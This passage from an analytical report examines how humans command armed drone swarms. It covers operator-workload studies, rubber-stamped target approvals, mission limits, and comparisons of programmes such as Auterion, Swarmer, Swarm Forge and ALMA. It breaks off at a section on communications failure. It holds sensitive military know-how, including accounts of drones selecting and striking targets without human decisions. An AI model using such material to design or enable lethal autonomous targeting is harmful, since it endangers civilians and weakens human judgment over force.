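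The measured number of robots one person can control varies with the task. In an urban search-and-rescue task, *Plan or not* (2014) found a fan-out of 2.30 for a robot that could make its own plans and 1.66 for one that could not. Oregon State University's *Drones for disaster response* reports that pilots could supervise four aircraft even in complex situations. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) consider a universal limit impractical to name because the limit depends on the task, the interface and what the swarm does. A claim that one person can control a hundred drones therefore means little unless it specifies what that person has to decide about them.

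### The OFFSET field exercises

The largest trials of one person supervising a swarm were part of OFFSET, a DARPA programme that sent ground robots and drones into mock towns on US Army training sites. It held its last field exercise at Fort Campbell in November 2021. Northrop Grumman's team reported that one user controlled 174 vehicles there, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground. A second team, led by Raytheon BBN, also measured the strain on its operators, and *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) concludes that one person can.

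The team had two operators, called swarm commanders in the study. Each saw a model of the town through a virtual-reality headset and had no direct view of the robots. The operator loaded a mission plan that the team had written beforehand, started its phases, and added orders, such as to survey a particular building. Orchestration software then picked nearby vehicles with suitable equipment, though the operator could also pick them. In an announcement by Oregon State University, Adams compares the job to that of an American football quarterback, who selects a play and makes minor adjustments.

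Sensors recorded the operators' heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, as well as the noise around them. Every five seconds an algorithm combined the data into a workload score, and a score of 60 or more counted as overload. Over twelve shifts, about 3% of the usable scores (377 of 12,181) reached that level.

Some periods were harder than the average suggests. When distinguished visitors came to watch, the team launched as many vehicles as it could, and 16% of the scores in the first 35 minutes showed overload. The longest continuous overload lasted four minutes and fifteen seconds, while the operator was trying to give orders to just thirty simulated vehicles on a day when the radio network kept failing. Malfunctions evidently strained the operators as well, and could matter more than the number of robots.

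Picking individual vehicles also strained the operators. One called it "tedious" and "error prone", and said that it left no attention for higher-level tasks. In one shift the software assigned real and simulated drones indiscriminately, so an operator had to pick out the simulated ones by hand, knowing that a mistake could endanger the safety crew. This is good evidence for letting software decide which drone goes, but much weaker evidence for letting it decide what the drones attack, because the operators were complaining about assignment.

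The "Yes!" also needs qualification. Both operators had helped develop the system and used it for several hours a week. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the team estimated visual workload with a model, although the work was largely visual. The hundred robots did not all move at once, and some were simulated. On the visitors' day, the operator deployed 103 different vehicles after the team had added thirty simulated ones. One person did run the swarm, but a team member told the operator which plans and orders to issue, and other people changed batteries and watched for hazards.

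For armed swarms, the most serious limitation is that nobody had to judge a target. Printed tags represented hostile fighters, civilians and explosive devices, and a robot read each tag's code and looked up its meaning in a table. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that software interpreting real scenes could make more false identifications and might increase the operator's workload. The team had tried live video in earlier exercises and found it little use outdoors, because the images were poor, bandwidth was limited and vehicles often lost contact. Without usable video, an operator asked to approve a target would have seen little more than an icon.

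In the programme's final shift, both operators ran the swarm together, one taking the west side of the team's area and the other the east. The first reported a lower workload, and the measurements stayed in the normal range. The second, whom the team did not measure, felt that the workload rose because of the extra talk and because it was hard to tell whose orders had caused what near the boundary. Ten people approving the targets of one swarm would probably have similar problems.

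### Workload and awareness in recent studies

An operator who isn't overloaded may still not know what the swarm is doing. Researchers call this knowledge situation awareness, which includes perceiving what is there, understanding what it means and anticipating what comes next. *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) tested it with six professional pilots, who inspected simulated buildings with up to 15 drones, using a headset that displayed the site as a three-dimensional miniature. They could supervise and control five to ten drones while staying aware of the situation. With more drones, they fell back on reacting to alerts.

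Five to ten drones is far below the hundred in OFFSET, but the results don't conflict, because Adams and colleagues measured strain and Xu and colleagues measured awareness. An operator can feel calm because they have stopped following most of the drones. That may be acceptable if they launch surveys and wait for results, but not if they must notice a bus beside a launcher. A study of six pilots inspecting buildings is weak evidence of how many drones an operator could follow in an attack.

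When a pilot selected a drone, an early version of the same project's display automatically centred on it, zoomed in and followed it. Pilots reached the controls faster but lost track of the wider mission, so the researchers made the transition gentler. An operator who examines one target closely may likewise miss what the other drones are doing.

Changes in a swarm's size also affect people. Hunt and colleagues showed 34 online participants seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones in four colours. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and the participants reported its colour and rated their workload. Small changes in the number of drones between clips hardly affected accuracy, but accuracy fell after increases of eight or more. When the swarm shrank slightly, participants tended to report at least as much workload as when its size stayed the same, as if some of the earlier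 effort lingered.

If that carries over to combat, an operator whose swarm loses drones one by one may not find the remaining drones much easier to monitor, and may miss things when reinforcements suddenly arrive. However, the task was deliberately simple. The researchers note that software can do most monitoring and that operators would spend more of their time assigning tasks and dealing with new problems.

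Operators' stress seems to rise when new problems appear. In *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex scenarios* (2026), 18 volunteers directed a swarm through a language model while sensors recorded their heart rate and skin sweat response. Their readings stayed comparatively steady while the swarm carried out its tasks unaided, but their stress rose when a sequence of tasks failed and they had to go back to the language model. A swarm designed to need human judgment only when something goes wrong may therefore need it when the operator is least able to give it.

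### Steering through leaders and waiting for the swarm to settle

According to Verbruggen, people can influence a swarm in four main ways. They can switch between prepared sets of behaviours, change settings such as the distance between drones, take control of selected drones, or alter the environment the drones respond to. To alter the environment, they might add a virtual marker that attracts drones to one area or keeps them out of another.

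Controlling a selected member means steering the swarm through a leader. The operator flies one drone or sends it occasional messages, and the others follow its signals or react to its movements, so the operator handles one drone instead of forty. But continuous steering works only if signals arrive with almost no delay and the operator receives constant updates. Verbruggen reports that indirect steering also gets harder as the swarm grows. The operator needs to think several steps ahead, too. *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (2025) lists what people need to know when guiding robots towards a target, including how the robots are spread around it and how many could be near it within the next few seconds.

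An older alternative is to send every robot the same command. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) tested this with simple robots in a large online study and found that people could steer them without special training. They moved objects faster with commands that attracted the robots than with commands that repelled them. They also did better when the display showed a very simple view of the swarm's state. A display that helps someone steer may therefore be bad for judging targets, because it leaves out the detail they would need to approve one.

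A swarm needs time after each command to exchange messages and take up its new positions, and a second command during that time can disrupt it. Researchers call the benefit of waiting "neglect benevolence". Verbruggen gives the example of an operator who keeps ordering a partly broken-up swarm to regroup. This may scatter the swarm further, when leaving it alone would have worked better. She calls this highly counterintuitive, and concludes that swarms may not suit tasks that need constant control or time-critical decisions, which include many military tasks.

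This complicates the fan-out formula, which assumes that a neglected robot gradually does worse. A swarm that is still settling does better for a while if nobody sends it a command. The best time for a command therefore depends on the state of the swarm as well as on when the operator is free.

Neglect benevolence needn't apply to every command, however. Drones have to reorganise when an operator orders them to surround a different building, but if the order is not to strike, each drone can obey on its own without taking up a new position. Designers can keep such an order separate from the commands that steer the group, so that nobody has to wait for a good moment to stop an attack.

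### Why a swarm is harder to control than one machine

Verbruggen's 2019 paper collects the reasons from research on swarm robotics. One is the number of possible situations. If each drone is either searching, attacking or returning, ten drones have 59,049 combinations of states, and twenty have about 3.5 billion. That is too many for an operator to learn to recognise or for a test programme to try.

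Another reason is that operators often cannot command the group's behaviour directly. They change what individual drones do, or the rules by which the drones react to one another, and the group's behaviour follows from that. Operators find the result hard to predict. They tend to judge a swarm by its visible shape, which can be a poor guide to how well it is performing.

Delay makes this worse because status reports that pass through a leader arrive late, so the operator may respond to a situation that no longer exists. At Fort Campbell, operators sometimes saw the robots' positions half a minute late or more and kept issuing orders.

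Engineers can also test that every drone meets its specification and still not know what the drones will do together. If the swarm makes a mistake, the engineers may not be able to recreate the circumstances that caused it.

Verbruggen considers these difficulties most pressing for decentralised swarms, especially emergent ones. Part of her account is out of date. She thought operational military swarms were a few decades away, but two years later OFFSET deployed more than a hundred robots in a mock town.

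Her expectation that operators would mostly choose from "playbooks" of prepared tactics has proved more accurate, since both OFFSET teams used something similar. She worried that a playbook reflects its designers' intentions more than its user's and leaves little room to change course. One of the operators at Fort Campbell similarly complained that they couldn't really amend a mission plan as new intelligence came in and had to issue separate orders instead.

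### Approvals that nobody reads

Requiring a person to approve each target before it is struck doesn't ensure that anyone considers the target, even though this requirement makes unit-level control look like the stronger form of human control. If an operator approves every prompt without reading it, each strike has a human approval on record, but no human has considered any of the targets. Verbruggen warns of operators on "mental autopilot", who neglect doubt, ambiguity and conflicting evidence. Stress, exhaustion and boredom can all produce this state, so it is a risk in quiet periods as well as intense ones.

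How much an approval achieves depends on what happens to the prompts that the operator has no time to read. Take the forty candidates a minute again, and suppose that two of them are civilian vehicles. The operator can examine four, chosen at random, and catches four out of five errors among those. On average, one minute would produce these strikes:

| What the operator does | Strikes on civilian vehicles | Strikes on real targets |
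|---|---|---|
| Approves all forty unread | 2 | 38 |
| Examines four and approves the rest | 1.84 | 38 |
| Examines four and refuses the rest | 0.04 | 3.8 |

If an operator examines four prompts carefully but the other 36 go through anyway, the careful work makes almost no difference. Their judgment is effective if they refuse every prompt they have not examined, but the swarm then loses nine-tenths of its strikes on real targets. A commander who chose a swarm for its speed will be under pressure not to accept that loss. Unit-level control therefore requires not only the operator's approval but also enough time, usable images and permission to let targets go.

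An operator who approves strikes without reading the requests still has some control. The strikes stop if the operator stops approving them, so an operator who hears that a ceasefire has begun can end the attack at once. The need for approval also means that no drone can attack without a working link to a person.

None of the experiments above shows how often operators of armed swarms would approve prompts without reading them. The OFFSET operators had no ambiguous targets to judge, and participants in the other studies inspected buildings, watched coloured dots or directed robots. The case proves that approving each target is not always the stronger form of control, but not that it usually fails. Armed forces could find out how often it fails by planting images of civilian vehicles among the prompts in training and counting how many the operators approve.

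*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a study of people who work with swarms in emergencies, argues that the ethical issue shifts from whether humans "stay in control" to whether they can understand what is happening and respond meaningfully. Whether they can do so is a better test of an approval than whether someone pressed the button. The same test applies to a commander who sets limits for a whole mission but doesn't approve individual targets.

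### How much judgment mission limits can carry

A commander may have hours to set mission limits, while an operator responding to a prompt has seconds. Defenders of swarm-level control argue that the commander can therefore exercise more judgment.

An example shows when they could be right. Suppose that 100 civilian lorries an hour use a road by day but only three by night, and that the swarm mistakes 5% of them for military vehicles. During a 20-minute attack by day, about 33 lorries would pass and the swarm would misidentify 1.7 on average. An operator who had time to examine every prompt and caught four out of five errors would reduce that to about 0.3. A commander who limited the attack to the night would reduce it to 0.05 without anyone having to approve individual targets.

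The commander's advantage depends on the forecast being right. If an accident elsewhere diverts the daytime traffic onto the road that night, the expected number of misidentified lorries returns to 1.7, and there is no operator checking each target who might notice the extra lorries. Mission limits therefore let the commander exercise the most judgment where conditions change slowly and the commander knows them well, such as on open sea, and the least in a town, where a street can fill within minutes. A shorter time window helps because it leaves less time for conditions to change.

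A commander can limit the total force a swarm uses, for example by allowing only six strikes. The swarm then cannot make a seventh, even if its software labels every lorry a tank. Requiring approval for each strike may not limit the total, because an operator could approve forty requests without reading them.

But a commander can also approve mission limits without reading them, perhaps by reusing yesterday's area and time or accepting whatever the planning software proposes. Verbruggen compares two US air-defence systems that differ in how much the commander specifies. For the naval system Aegis, commanders write a doctrine for each mission that sets how the system may operate in particular situations, and a person must insert a physical key before it can fire a missile. Operators of the land-based Patriot choose among modes that its makers programmed in advance. Verbruggen reports the argument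 that Aegis reflects the commander's intent, while Patriot reflects that of its designers and testers. By the same reasoning, a swarm commander who picks "urban, daytime, vehicles" from a menu has contributed much less than one who has studied the town and drawn a boundary around its school.

Designers can also combine the two approaches. The commander sets narrow limits, and the swarm acts within them and refers anything unusual to the operator. This reduces forty prompts a minute to a number that a person can examine. The weakness is that software must decide what is unusual. If it refers only low-confidence identifications, the operator will never review a lorry that it classifies as a tank with high confidence. A swarm could avoid some of these errors by also alerting the operator when the scene departs from the commander's forecast, for example when it counts thirty vehicles on a road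 where the commander expected one. It could count them without determining whether any were civilian.

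## Where current programmes put the human decision

In the armed swarms that companies and armed forces have described most fully, a person still chooses the targets, and software decides which drone strikes which target and when. The Pentagon's requirements for its next swarms call for drones that find, track and strike targets with little help from an operator, but do not specify who approves each target.

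To compare the programmes, it helps to ask who selects the target, who authorises force, what the leader drone or orchestration software decides, and what a person can still call off. Makers tend to describe the software's part in detail, because that is what they sell, but they are often vaguer about how an attack is approved or stopped.

### Auterion's strike demonstrations

On 8 January 2026, four drones attacked three mock tanks at Camp Blanding, a military training site in Florida. One drone led, and its three followers carried the warheads. Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* (2026) describes a Pentagon video in which the followers strike almost simultaneously. The test was the first experiment in Swarm Forge, a Pentagon programme to test drone swarms and get them to combat units quickly.

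Accounts differ on who chose the targets. The video's narrator says the leader drone "will identify what needs to be hit" and the followers then attack. Auterion, the company whose software coordinated the drones, told Breaking Defense that one human operator designated the targets and left the details to the AI. In Defence Industry Europe's *Auterion demonstrates live-fire drone swarm in U.S. test*, the company also says the operator authorised lethal force.

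Both accounts could be accurate. The leader may have found the tanks with its camera before the operator picked them on a screen, so that the machine identified the targets and a person selected them. Or the narrator may have been describing a later version that the Pentagon hopes to buy. Auterion knew best how its software worked that day, but it also has a commercial reason to stress the human's part, since US policy requires human judgment over the use of force. A recording of the operator's screen would show what the machine and the operator each did.

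The test could not show what happens when there are more targets than drones. Each follower had a tank to hit, so the software's assignments could not affect which tank escaped. Auterion calls the strike the first of its kind by a company using small, cheap drones in live fire, and the Pentagon's video supports the basic facts of one formation and three targets. An attack on three mock tanks falls well short of proving the company's claim that one soldier can now deliver the combat power of entire formations.

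An earlier Auterion demonstration used more drones, but the human role in it is less clear. According to DroneLife's December 2025 report, eight short-range attack drones and two fixed-wing ones completed the whole sequence from detecting targets to striking them. Human operators "supervised" while the software coordinated, which could mean that they approved every strike or only watched a map.

Bloomberg reported a third demonstration in August 2026, in which the operator made a much more specific choice. The operator looked through the lead drone's camera, picked five aim points on a tank and pressed one button, after which five drones finished the attack on their own. A person therefore chose both the target and where to hit it, while the software handled the flying and timing and perhaps assigned drones to aim points.

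This is unit-level control in the sense that a human chose the one object under attack, even though a single command launched five drones. Its weak point is the time between the command and the strike. If the drones need 40 seconds to reach the tank and the crew climbs out to surrender after 20, careful placement of the aim points would not protect them. They could be spared only if the operator was still watching, the lead drone's camera showed them, and a command to break off worked.

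### Swarmer's software in Ukraine

The best-described combat use is in Ukraine. The Wall Street Journal's *AI-Powered Drone Swarms Have Now Entered the Battlefield* (2025) reported on Ukrainian units that fight with small swarms run by software from the start-up Swarmer. *Drone Swarms Go to War*, the education company DeepLearning.AI's summary of that report, describes how people and drones divide the work.

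The operator first sets a zone in which the swarm looks for enemy positions. A reconnaissance drone sends back video, and the operator orders strikes on targets marked in the video. Two bombers then work out between them when each will attack, based on their distance from the target, their remaining battery power and their bombs. "You set the target and they do the rest," said an officer whose unit has used the swarm's software more than 100 times.

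So a human selects each target and authorises force against it, but the summary leaves unclear whether a person or software marks the targets in the video. If a person marks them, the operator relies on human judgment throughout. Software marking them would narrow the operator's choice much as a targeteer would.

The bombers' software also determines when an attack is over. The drones keep attacking until it detects that the target is destroyed, and each may carry as many as 25 small bombs. An operator who approves a strike on a dugout may therefore not know whether the drones will drop two bombs on it or fifty. If smoke hid the damage from the software, the bombing could continue after soldiers had come to collect the wounded. A human limit on the number of bombs per target would return that decision to a person without slowing the first strike.

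The operator can abort the mission, but can transmit to the swarm only once a minute, a limit meant to make enemy interference harder. If the need to abort arises at a random moment, the order will be delayed by 30 seconds on average and by up to 60. A bomber flying at 15 metres per second would cover 450 metres in the average delay and 900 metres in the longest. The operator can recall drones that are still on their way, but will often be too late to stop a bomb that is about to fall.

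Swarmer designed its software for up to 690 drones, had tested it with 25 and was preparing a test with 100. A typical combat mission, however, used three drones and a crew of three: an operator, a planner and a navigator. At that size, swarming has not yet given armed forces the reduction in personnel they want, although the same crew might be able to run more drones.

Accounts differ on how common such missions are. *Drone Swarms Go to War* calls swarms a battlefield "staple", while RUSI found no use on a meaningful scale. *The Army has received its first swarm drones*, an article from Norway's defence research institute (FFI), quotes the view that in Ukraine "every drone is flown by a dedicated operator". A hundred missions with three drones each would be about 300 flights, which is a lot of experience for one unit but very little in a war where drones cause most of the casualties. The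 evidence fits regular use by a few units better than a general change in how Ukraine fights.

OECD's *Pentagon Partners with Ukrainian Firm for AI-Driven Drone Swarm Technology* (2026) reports that Swarmer is now working with the American firm Powerus and the Pentagon's Drone Dominance Program on swarms that one operator can control. An American version need not keep the Ukrainian arrangement, in which a human gives an order for each target, because a customer can ask for different approval steps in the same software.

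### The Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator

With Swarmer's software, the operator points to a target on video. The Pentagon's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator (AVO) software is meant to let any member of the armed forces give orders in plain English to a whole mixed fleet of aircraft, ground vehicles and boats.

The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit launched the project on 13 January 2026 with the US Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, offering up to $100 million in prizes (DIU, 2026). The software must translate a commander's intent from speech, text or touch into instructions that machines can carry out, and it must work with vehicles from different makers. Companies had until 25 January to apply and had to be ready for tests within ten days of selection. The tests get harder each round, and a company that fails one cannot enter the next.

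Breaking Defense quotes two sample orders from the guidance for companies. One only puts five craft into a diagonal formation. Under the other, the vehicles hold position, save their batteries and wait for further tasks "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo".

The second order leaves several decisions open. A human drew the line, but the software must determine what counts as a threat, and the order doesn't specify what the vehicles should do when one crosses. A soldier would check standing orders or ask. If the software responded by attacking, it would turn an order to wait into an authorisation to use force. A fishing boat that drifted over the line could then become a target, although the person who gave the order never mentioned shooting.

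The software could ask the operator what to do, but frequent questions would conflict with the contest's other aims. According to Breaking Defense, the challenge is to adapt the plan to new information without stopping to ask the human for new instructions, partly because jamming or terrain may block the link. A reasonable design could let the software choose a new route on its own but prevent it from inferring permission to attack from an order that did not give it.

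The requirements give the human a substantial role. NextGenDefense reports that the swarms must operate within clearly defined constraints set by the operator. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, director of the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, said in DIU's announcement that the human, as "the ethical decision maker", must always understand what the system is doing and why.

The guidance also calls for a realistic display of which links are working and what the vehicles are doing on their own, to prevent "false assumptions of control". Engineers can test this requirement, which makes it more useful than a general promise of human control. During a trial, they could cut the link to three of ten vehicles and ask the operator which ones would still obey a recall. However, the display would only show the operator that control had been lost, not restore it.

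Ten months after the launch, there are no public results to compare with these aims. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reports the Pentagon's update of 19 November, in which the Pentagon promises to release the results when the challenge ends. In it, Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL who helps to run the Pentagon's drone effort, describes the operator as at the centre of autonomous operations and expects the software to reduce the operator's workload. Useful results would include how often the software misunderstood an order and how often the operator noticed the mistake before the vehicles acted.

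### What Swarm Forge asks companies to build

Swarm Forge is more relevant to the question of targets because its missions include strikes. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon preparing for drone swarm 'crucible'* (2026) reports that the Pentagon required each swarm in a June 2026 trial to fly at least four drones at once. Officials wanted to see "end-to-end autonomous completion" of missions such as reconnaissance and "Find, Fix, Finish", which means locating a target, determining its position and attacking it. Jamison (2026), in *DOW CDAO Selects 25 Companies for Crucible 2 Swarm Forge Initiative*, reports that 25 companies won a place.

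Under the request, operators should need to intervene only minimally to control the swarm, but the systems must remain under "meaningful human command". These requirements are compatible if "control" means steering and "command" means deciding what to attack. The wording does not exclude a swarm that flies itself and waits for a commander to approve every target. Nor does it exclude one that receives a single order in the morning and attacks whatever matches it all day, since its maker might also call that meaningful command.

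The request also covers recognition software that can adjust its confidence thresholds and target categories during a mission. Suppose a commander authorises attacks on any rocket launcher in a valley, and the software must be at least 90% confident to treat an object as a launcher. The drones find three objects that meet this threshold and five more that score between 70% and 90%. If the software lowers the threshold to 70%, the same order permits attacks on eight objects instead of three.

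An operator who lowers the threshold makes a new decision about force and can answer for it. If the software lowers it because of what it has learned from its surroundings, the order becomes broader without a human deciding that it should. The Pentagon asked for both "dynamic operator control" of the recognition models and learning in the field, so a company could build a system that works either way. A commander can keep the decision by including a minimum threshold in the mission limits.

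Officials also wanted decentralised control, so that the loss of one drone would not stop the swarm. The Florida formation, with its single "brain" drone, would meet this requirement only if another drone could take over. A company that removes the leader to meet it must then decide whether every drone may act on its own identification. Allowing this can increase the risk to bystanders.

The human role in swarms is similarly unclear in the US Army's experiments. In August 2026, soldiers at Fort Bragg tried out robotic equipment for breaching obstacles, including drone swarms. Oliverio (2026), in *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight*, reports that human decision-making remains central to the Army's approach. Her example is a gun turret for shooting down drones, which fired only with human authorisation. This example does not establish what the swarms' operators had to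 approve.

### Who will write the rules for US swarms

Armed forces normally settle such questions in doctrine, the agreed guidance on how they fight, and in orders based on it. In its request to companies, the Pentagon admitted that the United States lacks the doctrine to use cheap robots in large, coordinated numbers. DefenseScoop notes that the request did not explicitly address how Swarm Forge would fill that gap.

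A new headquarters might fill this gap. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). A one-page memo of 30 November sets out the next steps (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The Pentagon is to send President Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and the command is to reach initial operational capability by 1 October 2027. This kind of combatant command needs authority from Congress, but according to the memo, the defense secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not pass legislation.

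The command's approved mission is to bring the armed forces and industry together to build and sustain affordable unmanned systems at scale. Neither that mission nor the deadlines Vincent lists make anyone responsible for writing doctrine. Under US law, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff is responsible for joint doctrine, but Special Operations Command may develop doctrine for its own forces. Hegseth wants the new command to have "service-like authorities", so Congress could give it a similar power. The Army is also setting up its own Futures and Autonomous Systems Command, which Oliverio describes as bringing autonomous systems into formations from aviation to engineering. Different bodies could therefore write different rules for similar swarms.

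The timing may matter more than the author. Swarm Forge aims to produce packages of drones, software and tactics that are ready to move to combat units within 90 days. On that schedule, a package that passed the June trial could have been ready by late September 2026, a year before the new command's target date. Successful AVO companies are also supposed to move straight into further contracts.

If units receive swarms before doctrine, the software's default settings will guide what they do. Operators will get used to approving every target or only specifying an area, depending on which the program requires. Officers who write the doctrine later can change those defaults, but they will have to retrain people and possibly pay a company to rewrite its product. Trying equipment before fixing rules for it has some merit, since doctrine written without experience may be wrong. The Pentagon could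 still require early on that each package specify which decisions are reserved for a person.

### Shield AI's claims about reassignment in flight

The American company Shield AI makes some of the broadest claims about what drones can decide among themselves. Its Hivemind software acts as an onboard pilot. InternetUA's *ШІ вперше керував бойовими дронами у системі рою* (2026), a Ukrainian news report from June, describes a test in Oklahoma with two very different types of aircraft. The report is weak evidence for the details because it draws on another outlet's summary of an article about the company's announcement.

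According to this account, a V-BAT drone that can circle for hours relayed communications between the ground station and faster Hornet attack drones, made by Destinus. It passed on new tasks and coordinates when jamming affected the direct link. The team had loaded only a general mission plan before take-off. In flight, Hivemind took in new information, recalculated routes and redistributed targets among the aircraft without human intervention.

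How serious it is for software to redistribute targets depends on whether humans chose them. If people had listed the targets and one Hornet took over another's, the software was only assigning drones, but it may also have selected targets if the new information included objects that no human had chosen. InternetUA reports that the V-BAT relayed coordinates but doesn't identify who or what supplied them. It describes a joint flight and no strike, so the test may not have required anyone to authorise force. An abort order could presumably have travelled by the same relay as the tasks, although the report doesn't mention one.

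The developers quoted at the end of the report expect one soldier to give tasks to a whole fleet while the software works out how to carry them out. They describe swarm-level control, which takes fewer people but still involves a human operator, despite the headline's claim that the operator is no longer needed.

Shield AI makes the same two claims about its work on LUCAS, a low-cost American attack drone modelled on an Iranian one. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon selects Shield AI to plug swarm software into LUCAS drone* (2026) quotes the company's promise that the drones will "sense, decide, and act independently, without human intervention", while one human operator commands the swarm. For both to be true, "without human intervention" must apply only to what happens after the operator's order. How much the drones then decide depends on whether the operator names a specific target or only a kind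 of target.

US forces had already used LUCAS in combat against Iran before this May 2026 announcement. Those strikes show that the drone works as a weapon, but they are not evidence of a Hivemind swarm in battle, because Shield AI was describing what its software will do.

### Tests in which the machine chose the target

A Swedish test offers a clearer case of machine selection, though it involved a single drone rather than a swarm. In January 2026 a small drone flew over a test range, detected several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and dropped an explosive on it, according to InternetUA's *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі ШІ сам обрав ціль* (2026). BAE Systems Bofors is developing the drone, called ALMA, with AI from the start-up Scaleout. The flight became widely known only in September, through reports such as Amir's *This NATO-backed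 drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (2026). The full headline of that report adds that the drone relied on a map drawn by humans.

People set the mission's parameters and pressed the button to start it. The software then selected the target within those parameters. People presumably also influenced how it ranked targets, since software can rank an engineering vehicle above a lorry only if someone has given it a list, a score or examples to learn from. If a leader drone ran this software and sent its followers to the highest-ranked objects, the same ranking would determine what the whole swarm attacked first.

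A pilot with a continuous link to the drone stood by throughout the flight and could probably have stopped it, but did not step in. The test therefore showed that the drone could choose and strike a target without help, but not how it would behave with the link cut. BAE Systems Bofors did not mention the strike in its press release about the event. Scaleout has published an engineering account of tests at the same site, in which everything from first detection to final approach ran on board the drone. That account names another aircraft, so it may describe a different flight.

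The makers want to update such software quickly. 24 Канал's *Шведський стартап розробив малу ШІ-модель для автономного розпізнавання й атаки цілей дронами* (2026) reports Scaleout's claim that a model trained in the desert can adapt to a city within a day, using new sensor data. That could reduce mistakes in unfamiliar places. But a commander might approve an area based on tests of one version, then send drones running a newer one that recognises objects differently. To prevent this, someone would have to test each new version before the drones used it.

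Sweden's armed forces are also buying a system that requires a human decision between finding a target and striking it. The Danish company Nordic Wing is supplying the system, which pairs a scout drone with an attack drone. In Nordic Defence Sector's *A dream come true*, the company's representative, Münster, says a human must confirm the handover between the two. If the maker's description is accurate, the scout cannot commit the attack drone to a target on its own.

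The US Air Force tried a different arrangement in its Golden Horde tests of 2020 and 2021, using small guided bombs that exchanged data after release. In the first test, in December 2020, two bombs detected a GPS jammer, but the software selected two other targets that ranked higher under rules people had written beforehand. A software loading error then kept the new coordinates from reaching the navigation system, so the bombs fell on a fallback location. In the last test, in May 2021, a ground station redirected bombs to a new target in flight. The Air Force called the weapons semi-autonomous because they could attack only targets on an approved list.

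Golden Horde shows how a machine can select a target within limits set by people. People wrote the target list and the order of priority, and the software applied both to what it found. People also chose the fallback location, which determined the result when the software failed. If a commander expects errors, the fallback location deserves as much care as the target list.

The most serious report of machines selecting targets in combat remains unconfirmed. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) repeats a claim that Ukrainian forces tested drones with a "Terminator mode" near the town of Chasiv Yar around mid-2024. Once someone switched it on, the drones reportedly killed Russian soldiers without human oversight. If that is right, a person decided where and when to activate the mode, but not whom the drones killed. The account does not describe the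 drones coordinating, so it is not evidence of a lethal swarm.

Small Wars Journal treats the event as a one-off and notes that Ukraine's rules prohibit fully autonomous targeting in the final stage of an attack. Swarmer requires a human order for each target, which is consistent with such a rule. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who made the drones in the reported test, wants the rules to change. He is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptors that needs a human only for the last step. That step is easier to keep in interception than in many other attacks if the targets are unmanned drones in open sky, because the operator has fewer bystanders to look for, but the time for a decision may be very short.

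### British plans and Chinese swarms

Britain clearly wants drone swarms but has said less about how people would command them. According to RUSI, the government promises in its Defence Investment Plan to "deliver operational impact through AI-enabled swarms". RUSI thinks the nearest gains would come from letting one operator control many drones, and it warns that a focus on fully autonomous swarms would miss those gains. For example, the drones could change route or return by themselves when they meet jamming, while a person still made the decisions about targets.

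The British Army's 2026 warfighting experiment focused on swarms and brought together British, American and Australian troops (British Army, *Strength in swarms*, 2026). In a joint operation, a British operator might direct a swarm that includes American drones. Both countries would then need to agree whose approval releases a weapon, and the software would have to enforce that agreement on every aircraft.

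Evidence about Chinese swarms tends to concern their size, which does not show whether an officer would name the drones' targets or give them an area to search. RUSI cautions that visions of Chinese drone clouds over Taiwan are sometimes based on pre-programmed light shows. China has also flown real swarms, including one of 119 fixed-wing drones flown by the state-owned company CETC in 2017.

In *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), the American analyst Elsa Kania found that some Chinese strategists expected combat to become too fast for human decisions. An officer who believed that would have a reason to prefer giving the whole swarm one order over approving each target. But this forecast is nine years old and does not establish what the Chinese armed forces now allow.

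### The programmes compared

The table covers the systems for which public accounts answer at least some of the four questions. "Not reported" means the accounts discussed here do not settle the point. It does not mean "nobody".

| System and evidence | Who selects the target | Who authorises force | What the leader drone or software decides | What a person can call off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auterion, January 2026: live-fire test; human role from the company | The operator, though the Pentagon's narrator credits the leader drone with identifying targets | The operator | How the three followers carry out the attack | Not reported |
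| Auterion, August 2026: demonstration reported by Bloomberg | The operator, down to five aim points | The operator, with one button | Flight and timing of the five drones | Not reported after the button press |
| Swarmer in Ukraine: combat use reported by journalists | The operator, from targets marked in video | The operator, for each target | When each bomber strikes and when the target counts as destroyed | The mission, but the operator can transmit only once a minute |
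| AVO: requirements and a progress update, no published results | Not reported | Not reported | How to turn a spoken or written order into tasks | Depends on the link, whose state the display must show |
| Swarm Forge: requirements for the June 2026 trial | Open: a person or recognition software | Open, under "meaningful human command" | Roles, coordination and possibly changes to recognition thresholds | Not reported |
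| Shield AI in Oklahoma: company claims, third-hand | Not reported | Not reported; the account mentions no strike | Routes and which drone takes which target | Not reported |
| ALMA in Sweden: test of one drone | Software, within limits that people set | People, by setting the limits and starting the mission | Detection, ranking and attack | Probably the whole attack, through the standby pilot |
| Nordic Wing for Sweden: maker's description | A human confirms what the scout drone hands over | The human who confirms the handover | The scout finds targets, and the attack drone flies to them | Not reported after the handover |
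| Golden Horde, 2020–2021: Air Force tests with bombs | Software, from a list that people approved | People, by approving the list and rules | Which listed targets to attack and which bomb goes where | In the last test, a ground station could redirect bombs in flight |

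## What authority remains when communications fail

Most ways of calling off a swarm's attack depend on radio, which an enemy will try to jam. If the link fails, the commander still has authority over the drones but cannot control them, and what they do next depends on a rule that somebody chose before launch.

### Two links that can fail

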